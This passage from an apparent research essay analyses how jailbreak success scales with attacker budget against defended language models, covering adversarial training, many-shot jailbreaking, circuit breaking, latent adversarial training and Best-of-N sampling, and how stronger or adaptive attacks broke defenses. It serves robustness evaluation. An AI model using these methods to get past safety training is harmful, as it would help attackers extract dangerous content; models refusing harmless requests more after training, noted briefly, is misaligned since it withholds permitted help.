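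No such exponent exists for models trained on the random attack. Howe and colleagues also tested those models with the gradient attack, and Canale found that the attack's success rate never fell to the 10% target on any of the four tasks, at any model size or amount of training. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. More rounds of adversarial training may therefore not make up for a weak training attack.

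### When a flat curve means a stalled attack

A curve that stops rising could mean that the remaining requests are very hard to break, or that the attack has stopped making progress. Adversarial training makes this ambiguity more likely because it works directly against the attack's search. Howe and colleagues increased the number of attack steps during training because an attack of fixed strength eventually rarely succeeded. A tester who used only that strength would have seen a flat line near zero and could not have told how often a longer attack would succeed.

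Recording the loss at every step helps distinguish the possible causes. If the loss barely moves from the start, the cause may be gradient masking, in which better prompts exist but the gradient no longer points toward them. Training reinforces any change that makes the attack fail, whether it makes the model more resistant or only makes the gradient misleading. The same concern applies to later re-tests of circuit breaking, which changes the representations used to calculate the gradient.

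Testers can check for masking by comparing the swaps that the gradient ranks highest with randomly chosen ones. If both lower the loss by the same amount, the gradient carries no useful information. Testers can also run an attack that doesn't use gradients, or reuse strings optimized against an earlier version of the model. A gradient-guided attack uses more information, so if either alternative beats it with the same compute, masking is a likely reason.

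Howe and colleagues found that models of every size trained on the gradient attack also became more robust to beam search. This is some evidence that their robustness wasn't just gradient masking, but it is limited because beam search was the weaker attack to begin with.

If the loss falls steadily but ASR doesn't rise, the attack may have a poor objective. In an attack on a classifier, the loss directly measures the attacker's goal, which is to get a wrong label. Attacks on chat models often aim for something easier to calculate, such as an answer that opens by agreeing to help. A model might open that way and then refuse, or give a harmful answer with a different opening. Training it on many examples of agreeing and then refusing could flatten the ASR curve for attacks that use this objective without blocking other routes to harmful answers.

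Testers can check the attack's objective by using it to score refusals and known harmful answers. If the harmful answers don't score clearly better, the attack is optimizing the wrong thing. Testers can also repeat the attack with a different objective to see whether the flat curve depends on that choice.

Sometimes the loss falls and then stops at a different level in each run. This suggests that the search is getting stuck at strings that no single swap can improve, and that the attack needs more restarts from new random strings. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of breaking a given request before it gets stuck. The success rate of a single run then levels off at 20% no matter how many steps it has, while the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 89%.

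Restarts with fresh random strings are independent, so the formulas for repeated sampling apply, with each full run counted as one attempt. The chance that a run succeeds will vary by request, and the curve over restarts will reflect that variation. To test whether the flat part of a single-run curve reflects the search procedure, evaluators can divide the same total number of steps in several ways, such as one run of 1,280 steps or ten runs of 128, and plot the best result at each total. If success still rises with more restarts, the flat part does reflect the search procedure.

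An attack can also run without problems and still miss a weakness because it searches in the wrong place. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input, then tested them with strings inserted elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning, but that test took so much compute that they ran it only once per model.

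Moving the string is a simple case of an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat 12 defenses. A flat curve is better evidence of a strong defense if it stays flat after testers look for masking, try other objectives, add restarts, and adapt the attack to the training method.

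## Attack curves for models trained on more examples

The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained had to resist short strings of odd tokens. Chat models also face many-shot jailbreaking, which needs no search. The attacker fills one prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds the real request. Developers can respond by including such prompts in data-coverage training. In its 2024 study of the attack, Anthropic judged this training by its effect on the exponent, with discouraging results.

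### The many-shot power law

On requests involving deception, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time with one example in the prompt, 18% with 32, 51% with 128 and 73% with 205. Claude 2.0 dates from 2023, and some newer models seem to resist better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples, though it used different requests and a different judge. Both rates still rose as the prompt grew.

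Success rates reveal little about short prompts that almost never work, so Anthropic also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful answer written in advance. Its negative logarithm, averaged over requests, follows

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = Cn^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the height at one example and log C is the intercept. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples reduce the model's resistance. K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. It can be above zero even for a model that always complies, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability.

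If K is zero, the left side falls to t after (C/t)^(1/α) examples. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.25, and the attack works once the left side reaches 2. The table shows what three kinds of improvement would do, assuming 200 tokens per example.

| Change to the model | Examples needed | Length of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 51,000 tokens |
| C doubled | 4,096 | 820,000 tokens |
| α halved | 65,536 | 13 million tokens |
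| K raised from 0 to 2 | No number is enough | – |

The longest context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. The attack would still fit in a 10-million-token window if C doubled, but not if α halved.

### Training that moved only the intercept

Anthropic first plotted the curve at several points during ordinary supervised and reinforcement training on conversations. The training moved the intercept, making harmful answers less likely at the start of the curve. It did not reduce the exponent, so each further example in the prompt raised the probability of a harmful answer about as fast as before.

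The next experiments trained models on the attack itself. The supervised data contained prompts with one to ten examples, in every combination of harmful and benign questions and answers, always followed by a harmless final answer. Supervised training used up to about a billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 examples. The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten examples. In both cases the intercept rose, while the exponent stayed largely the same and K did not shift significantly.

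Supervised training did flatten one curve. Examples of benign answers in the prompt no longer made a benign answer more likely, because the model had already learned to give one by default. Examples of harmful answers could still lead it to give a harmful one.

Anthropic argues that raising the intercept alone only delays the attack, since a long enough prompt will still succeed. It accepts that the delay might be enough for a product with a limited context length, because even a modest rise in the intercept multiplies the number of examples needed. But limiting the context makes a model less useful, and attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks that lower the intercept again. In the table, a second technique that halved C would reduce the number of examples needed from 4,096 to 256. Anthropic tried one combination that raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt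 length and another that had mixed effects.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so had larger exponents. A developer who applied the same training to a bigger model could therefore get a steeper attack curve.

The delay argument goes further than its evidence. The models trained on attacks were tested on prompts with at most 30 examples, three times as many as the longest prompt in their training data. Anthropic observed the power law up to hundreds of examples, but in models without this targeted training.

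### What the model expects and how fast it learns

One explanation for the stubborn exponent is that safety training changes what a model expects at the start of a conversation, but not how it learns from the prompt. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. They treat the model as if it weighed several hypotheses about the text it is reading. In the simplest case there are two, that the assistant complies with harmful requests or that it refuses. After n examples of compliance, the odds in favor of the first are

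(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(rn)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the probabilities of complying and refusing before any examples. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of an example of compliance under each hypothesis, and r is how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose the prior odds of compliance are one in a million and each example doubles them. After 20 examples, the odds are about even. If safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more examples to reach even odds.

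Real models learn less from each additional example, which makes the delay longer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with

log odds = log prior odds + γN^c

N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and c is below 1 when examples have diminishing effects. The odds are even when

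N = (−log prior odds / γ)^(1/c)

If c is 0.5 and the original model again needs 20 examples, the thousandfold cut in the prior odds raises that number to 45. This is still a delay, and it leaves γ and c unchanged.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about personality traits, such as psychopathy. They shifted the prior by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal representations as it runs. The predicted number of examples needed to switch the model's behavior had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number. Changing the prior can therefore move a many-shot curve as predicted, but the experiment did not examine whether safety training works by changing the prior.

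Arora and colleagues addressed that question more directly by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-trained version. According to their fits, the extra training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but did not make the behavior harder to learn from the prompt. With enough examples, both versions assigned the harmful pattern a probability close to 1. This result, from a 2024 model, agrees with Anthropic's. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and instruction training includes much more than safety training.

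Arora and colleagues' experiments on small artificial models suggest that the amount of training matters. Each model first learned sequences from five random sources, then received further training to favor one of them. A little further training mainly changed the prior. Enough of it also made the model lose some of its knowledge of the other four sources. Larger models needed more training before examples in the prompt stopped getting them to produce sequences from those sources. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs damaged the model's knowledge more, including its knowledge of the source it was supposed to favor. An unchanged exponent may therefore mean that a model received too little safety training. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction training may still use too little compute relative to pretraining.

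The fitted curves alone can't confirm the explanation. Across seven instruction-trained models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve that makes no assumption about priors. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

Newer evidence from small models also supports a role for the prior, though not an exclusive one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, studied why a model becomes slower to adopt a more complex rule after further training. In their experiments, the training data shifted the prior, while the training objective changed how sharp the model's predictions were. The task was to infer simple number rules, which is very different from refusing harmful requests.

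### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) that data-coverage training can change the exponent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks followed by a proper answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that preserved the model's normal abilities.

Half of the attacks used the model's own markers for who is speaking. The rest used improvised markers, because a company hosting a model can strip the real ones from a user's input. The table shows how training changed the curve for attacks with improvised markers. The training data included other examples from the first and last test sets, but none from the middle two.

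| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first source | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults to the user | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A negative slope means that more examples help the attacker. Training reduced the negative slope by about 40% on the first test set and removed it on three others. On the last two sets, the intercept hardly moved, so the change was mainly in the exponent.

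The slopes look much smaller than those for repeated sampling because the vertical axis is different. Judging by the published endpoints, each slope is the change in the logarithm of the average negative log-probability per token when the number of examples doubles. Even the steepest slope corresponds to an exponent below 0.1. Much of a long answer's negative log-probability comes from its exact wording, which varies whether or not the model is willing to help.

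With the real markers and the longest prompts, two judges found that the untrained model gave inappropriate answers to about 45% of requests from the first source and insulted the user in about 96% of the insult tests. After training, the rate of inappropriate answers fell to 2% according to both judges, and the rate of insults fell to 0% according to one judge and 3% according to the other.

A model that ignored every example in its prompt would also have a flat attack curve, but it would be much less useful. Anthropic warned that the attack may rely on the same mechanisms as ordinary learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore tested their model on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from the prompt, and it did essentially as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests, but judges preferred the original model's style in long harmless conversations.

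Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anthropic to the improvised markers in their training data. They report that without these markers, the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set. This supports using varied examples, but the two experiments also differed in the length of the attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks containing 8 to 65 examples and tested on attacks with up to 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest training attack. Anthropic tested at up to three times the training length.

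The curves may not stay flat beyond that range. On the first test set, where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 examples. That prompt would be about 32,000 tokens long, four times the 8,192-token context window they used but far below the longest windows available. They suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it appeared.

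Their straight-line fit also leaves out K. In Anthropic's formula, the slope on logarithmic axes at any point is

α × Cn^(−α) / (Cn^(−α) + K)

Training could flatten this line by lowering α or raising K. Either would help the defender, but a long enough prompt can still approach the same floor if only α is lowered, while a higher K raises the floor.

### From short attacks to longer ones

Training on very long attacks takes a lot of compute, so a developer needs to know how well training on short ones protects against them. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied this for gradient-guided attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a request. The researchers trained five open models, all released before 2025, against strings of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them against strings of 5 to 120.

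The attack success rate tended to rise with the ratio

√(length of the string in the test) / (length of the string in training)

When the test used the same attack as the training, the correlation between this ratio and the success rate was above 0.7 for every model. Training on strings of 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks using strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. Fu and colleagues also proved that an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer trained on linear regression depends on the same ratio, which gives the pattern some theoretical support.

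If the success rate depended on this ratio alone, doubling the training length would let a model withstand strings four times as long at the same success rate. For Vicuna 7B, doubling it from 20 to 40 tokens raised the training time from 13.8 to 18.2 hours, so the exchange looks favorable for the defender. But taken literally, the square-root rule describes a large delay without a better exponent, because multiplying every length by four moves the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic axis and leaves its slope unchanged.

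Fu and colleagues did not fit an attack exponent, so their measurements do not establish either kind of change. String length is also a different budget from the number of examples in a prompt or the number of optimization steps, and the rule may not hold for those other budgets.

The benefit of longer training strings also depended on the attack. Against an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 84% to 42%. Training on 50-token strings reduced it only to 55%, so longer strings did not remove the need to train on other kinds of attack.

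### Single-budget results from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested two newer training methods, MTSA and MUSE, which use attacks spread over several conversation turns. On HarmBench requests, MTSA cut the many-shot success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and 14.5% with MUSE.

These results don't give an intercept or an exponent, because each trained model has a score at only one prompt length. That length is also uncertain: in the main results, all of these rates are for 32 examples, but in a later passage, 63.5% is Llama's rate at 64 examples, and Qwen's rate rises from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 examples. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 9% to 28% on one test, so some of its gain may come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

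Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier of harmful content, as their main judge. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a problem with this judge in many-shot tests. The prompt contains hundreds of harmful exchanges, and a model that is working poorly may repeat parts of them instead of answering the new request. Llama Guard 3 can count the repeated text as a successful attack. Longer prompts offer more text to repeat, so this error could make a curve look steeper than it is. It could also affect two training methods differently if one leaves the model more prone to repetition.

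## Attack curves for models trained on their internal representations

Data-coverage training on many-shot attacks did not change the exponent in one experiment and lowered it in another. Mechanism-targeting training might do better because it acts on the computation that produces a harmful answer rather than on the prompts that lead to one. In 2024, researchers ran Best-of-N sampling against a circuit-broken version of Llama 3 8B, and one of them later said that the exponent had changed. These results are historical, since all the tested models date from 2024 or earlier.

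### How circuit breaking works

Zou and colleagues start with a harmful and a benign set of text. For the harmful set, they had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed anything too close to a HarmBench request. The benign set contains ordinary conversations and questions that sound dangerous but are harmless.

A model that already refuses harmful requests needs different training data. As it reads such a request, its internal state may already be leading to a refusal, which training would then disrupt. For Llama 3, the researchers therefore used harmful answers without the requests. They also added refusals to the benign set so that training would preserve them.

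On harmful text, the loss is based on the cosine of the angle between the representations of the frozen original and the model in training, taken at two layers. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular:

harmful loss = max(0, cos(r_original, r_new))

The two models are identical at first, so the cosine between their representations is 1. Training lowers it until the new representation is perpendicular to the old one. At that point the loss is zero and no longer changes the representation.

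On benign text, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

benign loss = ‖r_original − r_new‖

The total is a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × harmful loss + α(t/2T) × benign loss

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps, and α is a constant. All the weight is on the harmful loss at first, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

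Neither loss involves an attack or specifies what the model should write in place of the harmful answer, so the model may refuse or break off into nonsense. It may also start to answer before its representations change, as Mistral 7B did with one prompt. By contrast, when the researchers gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer, its representations changed before it generated a word.

The tests on Mistral 7B included R2D2, a model adversarially trained against a gradient attack. The table gives attack success rates for five of the ten tests.

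| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

R2D2 did better against the kind of attack it had trained on and against translation, while the circuit-broken model did better in the other eight tests. One would expect this pattern if circuit breaking depends less on foreseeing the attack. But R2D2 is a separate model that had only supervised training, so the safety method may not explain the whole difference. Each rate also comes from a single attack budget, so the table contains no information about exponents.

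### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training looks for a prompt that breaks the model. Latent adversarial training looks for a change to the model's internal representations that has the same effect, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version with two alternating steps:

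- Attack: choose δ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with a limit on the size of δ
- Defense: change the weights to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), harmless answer)

Here f is the part of the model that turns the request x into representations, g is the part that turns them into an answer, and L is a loss that is small when the model assigns the given answer a high probability. One change δ is meant to stand in for many prompts that nobody has thought of.

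The experiments included a control that used refusal training on the same harmful requests and paired answers but without δ. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone raised the success rate of a rewriting attack from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the version with latent attacks lowered it to 3.3%. Refusal training alone lowered the success rate of a many-shot attack combined with a gradient search from 16.5% to 3.3%, and the latent version lowered it to zero. The latent version also perturbed the representations of the input tokens and used nine times as much training compute, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of the latent attacks. The latent version also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 2.5 points.

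Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2-style adversarial training on Llama 2 7B. Their method did as well or better on all but one measure and used less than 1/700 of the computation.

Each of these results was also measured at a single attack budget. The many-shot result is the closest to Anthropic's experiments, but a success rate of zero at one prompt length is consistent with many different curves. The judge's errors also make it hard to draw a curve. The researchers estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers it counted as successful attacks were false positives. These false positives make the model look somewhat weaker in a short test, but over thousands of attempts they could determine the shape of the curve.

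### What both methods still need from examples

Both methods depend on examples of harm, so they differ from data-coverage training only in degree. Latent adversarial training uses harmful requests, each with a harmful and a harmless answer, plus a benign dataset. That is at least as much data as ordinary refusal training needs. Circuit breaking doesn't need examples of attacks, but it needs harmful answers that cover whatever the developer wants to prevent.

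Zou and colleagues tested how much this coverage matters by dividing the harmful set into six categories and training a separate model on each. Every model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its resistance in the others depended largely on how close they were to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

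A gap in coverage can make an exponent look better than it should. Suppose circuit breaking covers 80% of the requests in a test set, and an attack succeeds on 10% of those within 100 attempts and 30% within 1,000. The exponent for the covered requests is 0.28. If the other 20% come from a category missing from the training data and the attack succeeds on them immediately, ASR for the whole set is 28% after 100 attempts and 44% after 1,000. ASR is higher for the whole set than for the covered requests at both budgets, but the exponent is lower, at 0.19. Testers therefore need a curve for each category of harm as well as one for the whole set.

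### Best-of-N sampling against a circuit-broken model

Hughes and colleagues ran their attack, which needs no access to a model's weights, on the circuit-broken Llama model that Zou's team had released. Within 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. Circuit breaking therefore made the attack fail on eight times as many requests, but the attack still succeeded on about half.

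The paper identifies the ordinary model used as the baseline as Llama 3 8B in its setup but as Llama 3.1 8B in its results. Llama 3 is more likely, because the circuit-broken model is a version of Llama 3 8B and because Schaeffer and colleagues, who reanalyzed the same data, also call the baseline Llama 3 8B. If the baseline was Llama 3.1, some of the gap could come from differences between the two releases.

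The 52% may also be too low, because each false alarm from the judge ended the attack on that request early. A model that breaks off into nonsense could produce more false alarms than one that refuses politely.

### Did the exponent change?

In December 2024, someone in an online discussion asked whether any defense changes the exponent for Best-of-N sampling, since defenses against many-shot jailbreaking seemed only to shift the curve. One of the researchers behind Best-of-N replied that circuit breaking changes it "a bit" compared with Llama 3, whereas Anthropic's training on many-shot attacks had left the slope unchanged. The researcher guessed that adversarial training on Best-of-N attacks might also leave it unchanged, but the team had not yet tried this.

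The remark is based on a graph by Hughes and colleagues, who listed no fitted exponents for the two curves in the main text or in the appendices on their text experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues published fitted values for six other models, but their table has only dashes for Llama 3 8B and no row for the circuit-broken model.

The dashes are there because the ordinary model's curve didn't follow a power law. According to Schaeffer's team, the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so the data had no tail of extremely hard requests to produce a power law, and −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law would. This seems to contradict the 94% success rate, probably because their analysis used the judge's verdicts from before the human review. The review would then have reclassified about ten of the 159 requests as unbroken, which also fits the flattening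 that Hughes's team saw at large N and attributed to the review.

So the ordinary curve steepens with one set of verdicts and flattens with the other. It has no fixed exponent in either case to compare with the circuit-broken model's. The slope of a line fitted to it depends on the range of attempts and on which verdicts the researcher used.

A steepening baseline can also make a pure delay look like a better exponent, as in the earlier log-normal example. The curves in the next table are invented, except that they end at the published 94% and 52%. The values of p again have a log-normal spread across requests, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and a request counts as broken after N attempts if its p is above 1/N. In this example, circuit breaking only divides every p by 32. Each exponent is the slope of −log(ASR) since the row above.

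| Attempts | Ordinary model: ASR | Ordinary model: exponent | Circuit-broken model: ASR | Circuit-broken model: exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | – | 2.6% | – |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.51 | 17% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 0.74 | 52% | 0.43 |

The circuit-broken model has a much smaller exponent in both rows, even though the only difference is that the attacker needs 32 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. At equal success rates, the exponents are the same. The circuit-broken model also has an exponent of 0.51 as its ASR rises from 33% to 71%, but this rise occurs between about 3,200 and 32,000 attempts, and the real test stopped at 10,000. We would therefore expect to see a small change in slope even if circuit breaking had not changed the shape of the curve.

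Some evidence suggests that the real effect was less uniform than this. If circuit breaking had divided every p by the same number, the order of difficulty would have stayed the same. Hughes and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 between the circuit-broken model and the others. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because repeat runs on GPT-4o mini had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86.

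Many requests tied for last place because they never broke, which could lower a correlation. But half of the requests also never broke on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers singled out only the circuit-broken model. Circuit breaking probably did make some requests much harder while barely affecting others. That doesn't establish a smaller exponent, because the exponent depends on how common each value of p is, not on which requests have it. Training that made easy requests hard and hard requests easy could leave the exponent unchanged.

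### Two exponents that measure different things

Another weakness of the contrast with many-shot training is that the two exponents measure different things. Anthropic's exponent describes how quickly a model learns from the examples in a prompt, and a tester could in principle measure it on a single request. The Best-of-N exponent comes from how difficulty varies across requests, so it doesn't exist for a single request.

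The vertical axes also differ. One is based on the probability the model gives to a prewritten harmful answer, and the other on the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. Training could slow a model's learning from examples without changing how difficulty is distributed across requests, or the reverse. The models also came from different companies. Comparing the strategies would require training two copies of one model, one by each method, and running both attacks on both copies.

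Attackers can also combine the two budgets. Hughes and colleagues put 100 examples of a model complying in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then varied the whole prompt at random. This cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218. Each attempt was much longer, so the number of tokens fell proportionally less than the number of attempts. They tested this only on ordinary models, so it isn't known how much of the circuit-broken model's advantage would remain.

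### Re-tests with stronger attacks

The original tests of circuit breaking included an attack that optimizes the numbers representing the prompt's words inside the model and doesn't have to settle on actual words. It succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to the circuit-broken Llama model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought this suspiciously low, because an attack with so much freedom nearly always succeeds in other areas of machine learning. They repeated the test a month later with a few changes:

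| Version of the attack | Circuit-broken Mistral 7B | Circuit-broken Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checking 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first change required no extra compute from the attacker. Nearly half of the apparent resistance to the original attack therefore came from flaws in the attack's search. Such flaws are one of the possible causes of a flat curve described earlier for adversarial training. Fixing them raised the success rate on Llama by 42 percentage points at the same budget, which is more than many of the differences between training methods that such tests are meant to detect.

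For the second change, which did increase the budget, Schwinn and Geisler collected 20 answers to each request at different stages of the optimization and counted a success if any of them was harmful. This broke the remaining half of the requests, which suggests that many of the earlier failures were near misses. The judge's errors were too few to explain the result. In a manual check, the researchers found that the judge had wrongly flagged one answer, to a request that also had harmful answers, and had missed three harmful ones.

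The attack had a 100% success rate against the models with circuit breaking, but also against three models without it, so at this budget it can't distinguish protected models from unprotected ones. Circuit breaking may still help, because the protected models might have taken many more steps to break. A curve of success against steps would have shown whether they did, but the published results cover only the final budget. The attack needs the model's weights, so it mainly concerns models that anyone can download. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check on claims of robustness.

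Hughes and colleagues also found that results depended on the attack when they tested Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with other, undisclosed defenses. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, nine of the ten attacks had never succeeded against it. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, standard Best-of-N sampling reached a 5% success rate within 6,000 attempts. After they added a system prompt designed for Cygnet, the rate was 67% according to their text and 86% according to their graph's caption, and the curve was much steeper. A tester who had stopped at the standard attack would have concluded that Cygnet's curve was nearly flat. Neither curve measures circuit breaking alone, because Cygnet also uses the undisclosed defenses.

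About 90% of the Cygnet answers that the judge flagged contained a message saying that the model had been short-circuited. The interruption had worked, but only after the model had given some harmful information. Hughes's team counted these answers as successes because even a fragment can help an attacker. Requiring a complete answer would have produced far fewer successes and could have changed the model's exponent. The choice of standard affects circuit breaking more than ordinary refusal training, because a model that refuses at the outset produces no fragment to judge.

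## What a better exponent implies about larger attacks

Even if testers could measure two exponents without error, they would still have to work out what the difference means for an attacker with a far larger budget, and whether they can learn anything from it about how each model's training works.

### Where two curves cross

In an invented example, an attack breaks 40% of requests on one model and 20% on another within 100 attempts per request. The attack's failure rate falls in proportion to N^(−exponent), where N is the number of attempts per request. The exponent is 0.15 for the first model, which we can call the flat model, and 0.45 for the second, the steep model.

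| Attempts | Flat model: ASR | Steep model: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 20% |
| 260 | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 79% | 96% |

The steep model is safer up to about 260 attempts. At 10,000, the flat model still withstands the attack on 30% of requests, three times as many as the steep model. If F is each model's failure rate after n attempts and b is its exponent, the curves cross at

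N = n × (F_steep / F_flat)^(1/(b_steep − b_flat))

Here the curves cross at 100 × (0.8/0.6)^(1/0.30), or about 261 attempts. The result depends heavily on the gap between the exponents. With the same rates at 100 attempts, the curves would cross at about 1,800 attempts if the gap were 0.10 and at about 32,000 if it were 0.05. A small advantage in the exponent may therefore help only at budgets that no attacker has.

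The crossing point also depends on which quantity is on the vertical axis. If the same two exponents described −log(ASR) instead of the failure rate, the lines would cross at about 650 attempts. The steep model's failure-rate line also can't extend below 61 attempts, because it reaches 100% there.

The curves for two real models cross in the same way in the data from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attacks used random text changes, and the HarmBench classifier judged the responses. The fitted Beta distributions give a one-attempt attack success rate of 5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 15% on GPT-4.1 mini, and the fitted curves meet at about 50 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% on Llama and 92.6% on GPT-4.1 mini, so Llama ended up slightly less robust despite its lower one-attempt rate.

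### What a higher intercept can buy

A developer who can't change the exponent b can still make attacks require many more attempts. Under the power law for −log(ASR), doubling the coefficient a multiplies the attempts needed for any given ASR by about ten if b is 0.3.

The next table shows an invented model with a = 3 and b = 0.3, and two ways to improve it.

| Attempts | Original model | a doubled to 6 | b cut to 0.2 |
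|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 5% | 15% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 69% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 83% | 74% |

Doubling a protects better up to about 1,000 attempts, and lowering the exponent b by 0.1 protects better beyond that. In general, multiplying a by m and lowering b by d protect equally well at m^(1/d) attempts. If training lowered b by only 0.05, it would protect better than doubling a only beyond about a million attempts.

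The intercept is therefore the better guide when something keeps the attacker's budget below the point where the curves cross. For example, a company might block accounts after several suspicious requests, or the attacker might run out of money. The developer should then compare success rates at the largest plausible budget and can ignore the curves beyond it.

Attackers may also stop because further attempts raise the success rate too little. In the 2024 experiments by Hughes and colleagues, increasing attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 100 to 1,000 raised the listed cost from $14 to $135 and the success rate from 41% to 63%. The next tenfold increase raised the cost to $1,352 and the success rate to 78%. Each additional percentage point cost about 14 times as much in the second step as in the first.

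The two kinds of improvement also reinforce each other. Doubling a multiplies the required attempts by about five if the exponent is 0.45 and by about 100 if it is 0.15. A developer who expects to keep raising the intercept therefore has reason to care about the exponent, even if attackers' budgets are modest today.

### A flat curve from uneven protection

A model can have a small exponent because it resists attacks extremely well on some requests and badly on others. Suppose that on one model, each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding for half the requests and a one-in-a-million chance for the other half. On a second model, each attempt has a 1% chance for every request.

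| Attempts | Uneven protection: ASR | Even protection: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 100% |

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the failure rate has an exponent of almost zero for the uneven model and about 4 for the even one. But a developer could produce the uneven model without any general defense, through very piecemeal data-coverage training that uses a huge number of examples for half the kinds of harm and neglects the rest. So a flat curve is not evidence that training has changed a mechanism shared by all harmful answers.

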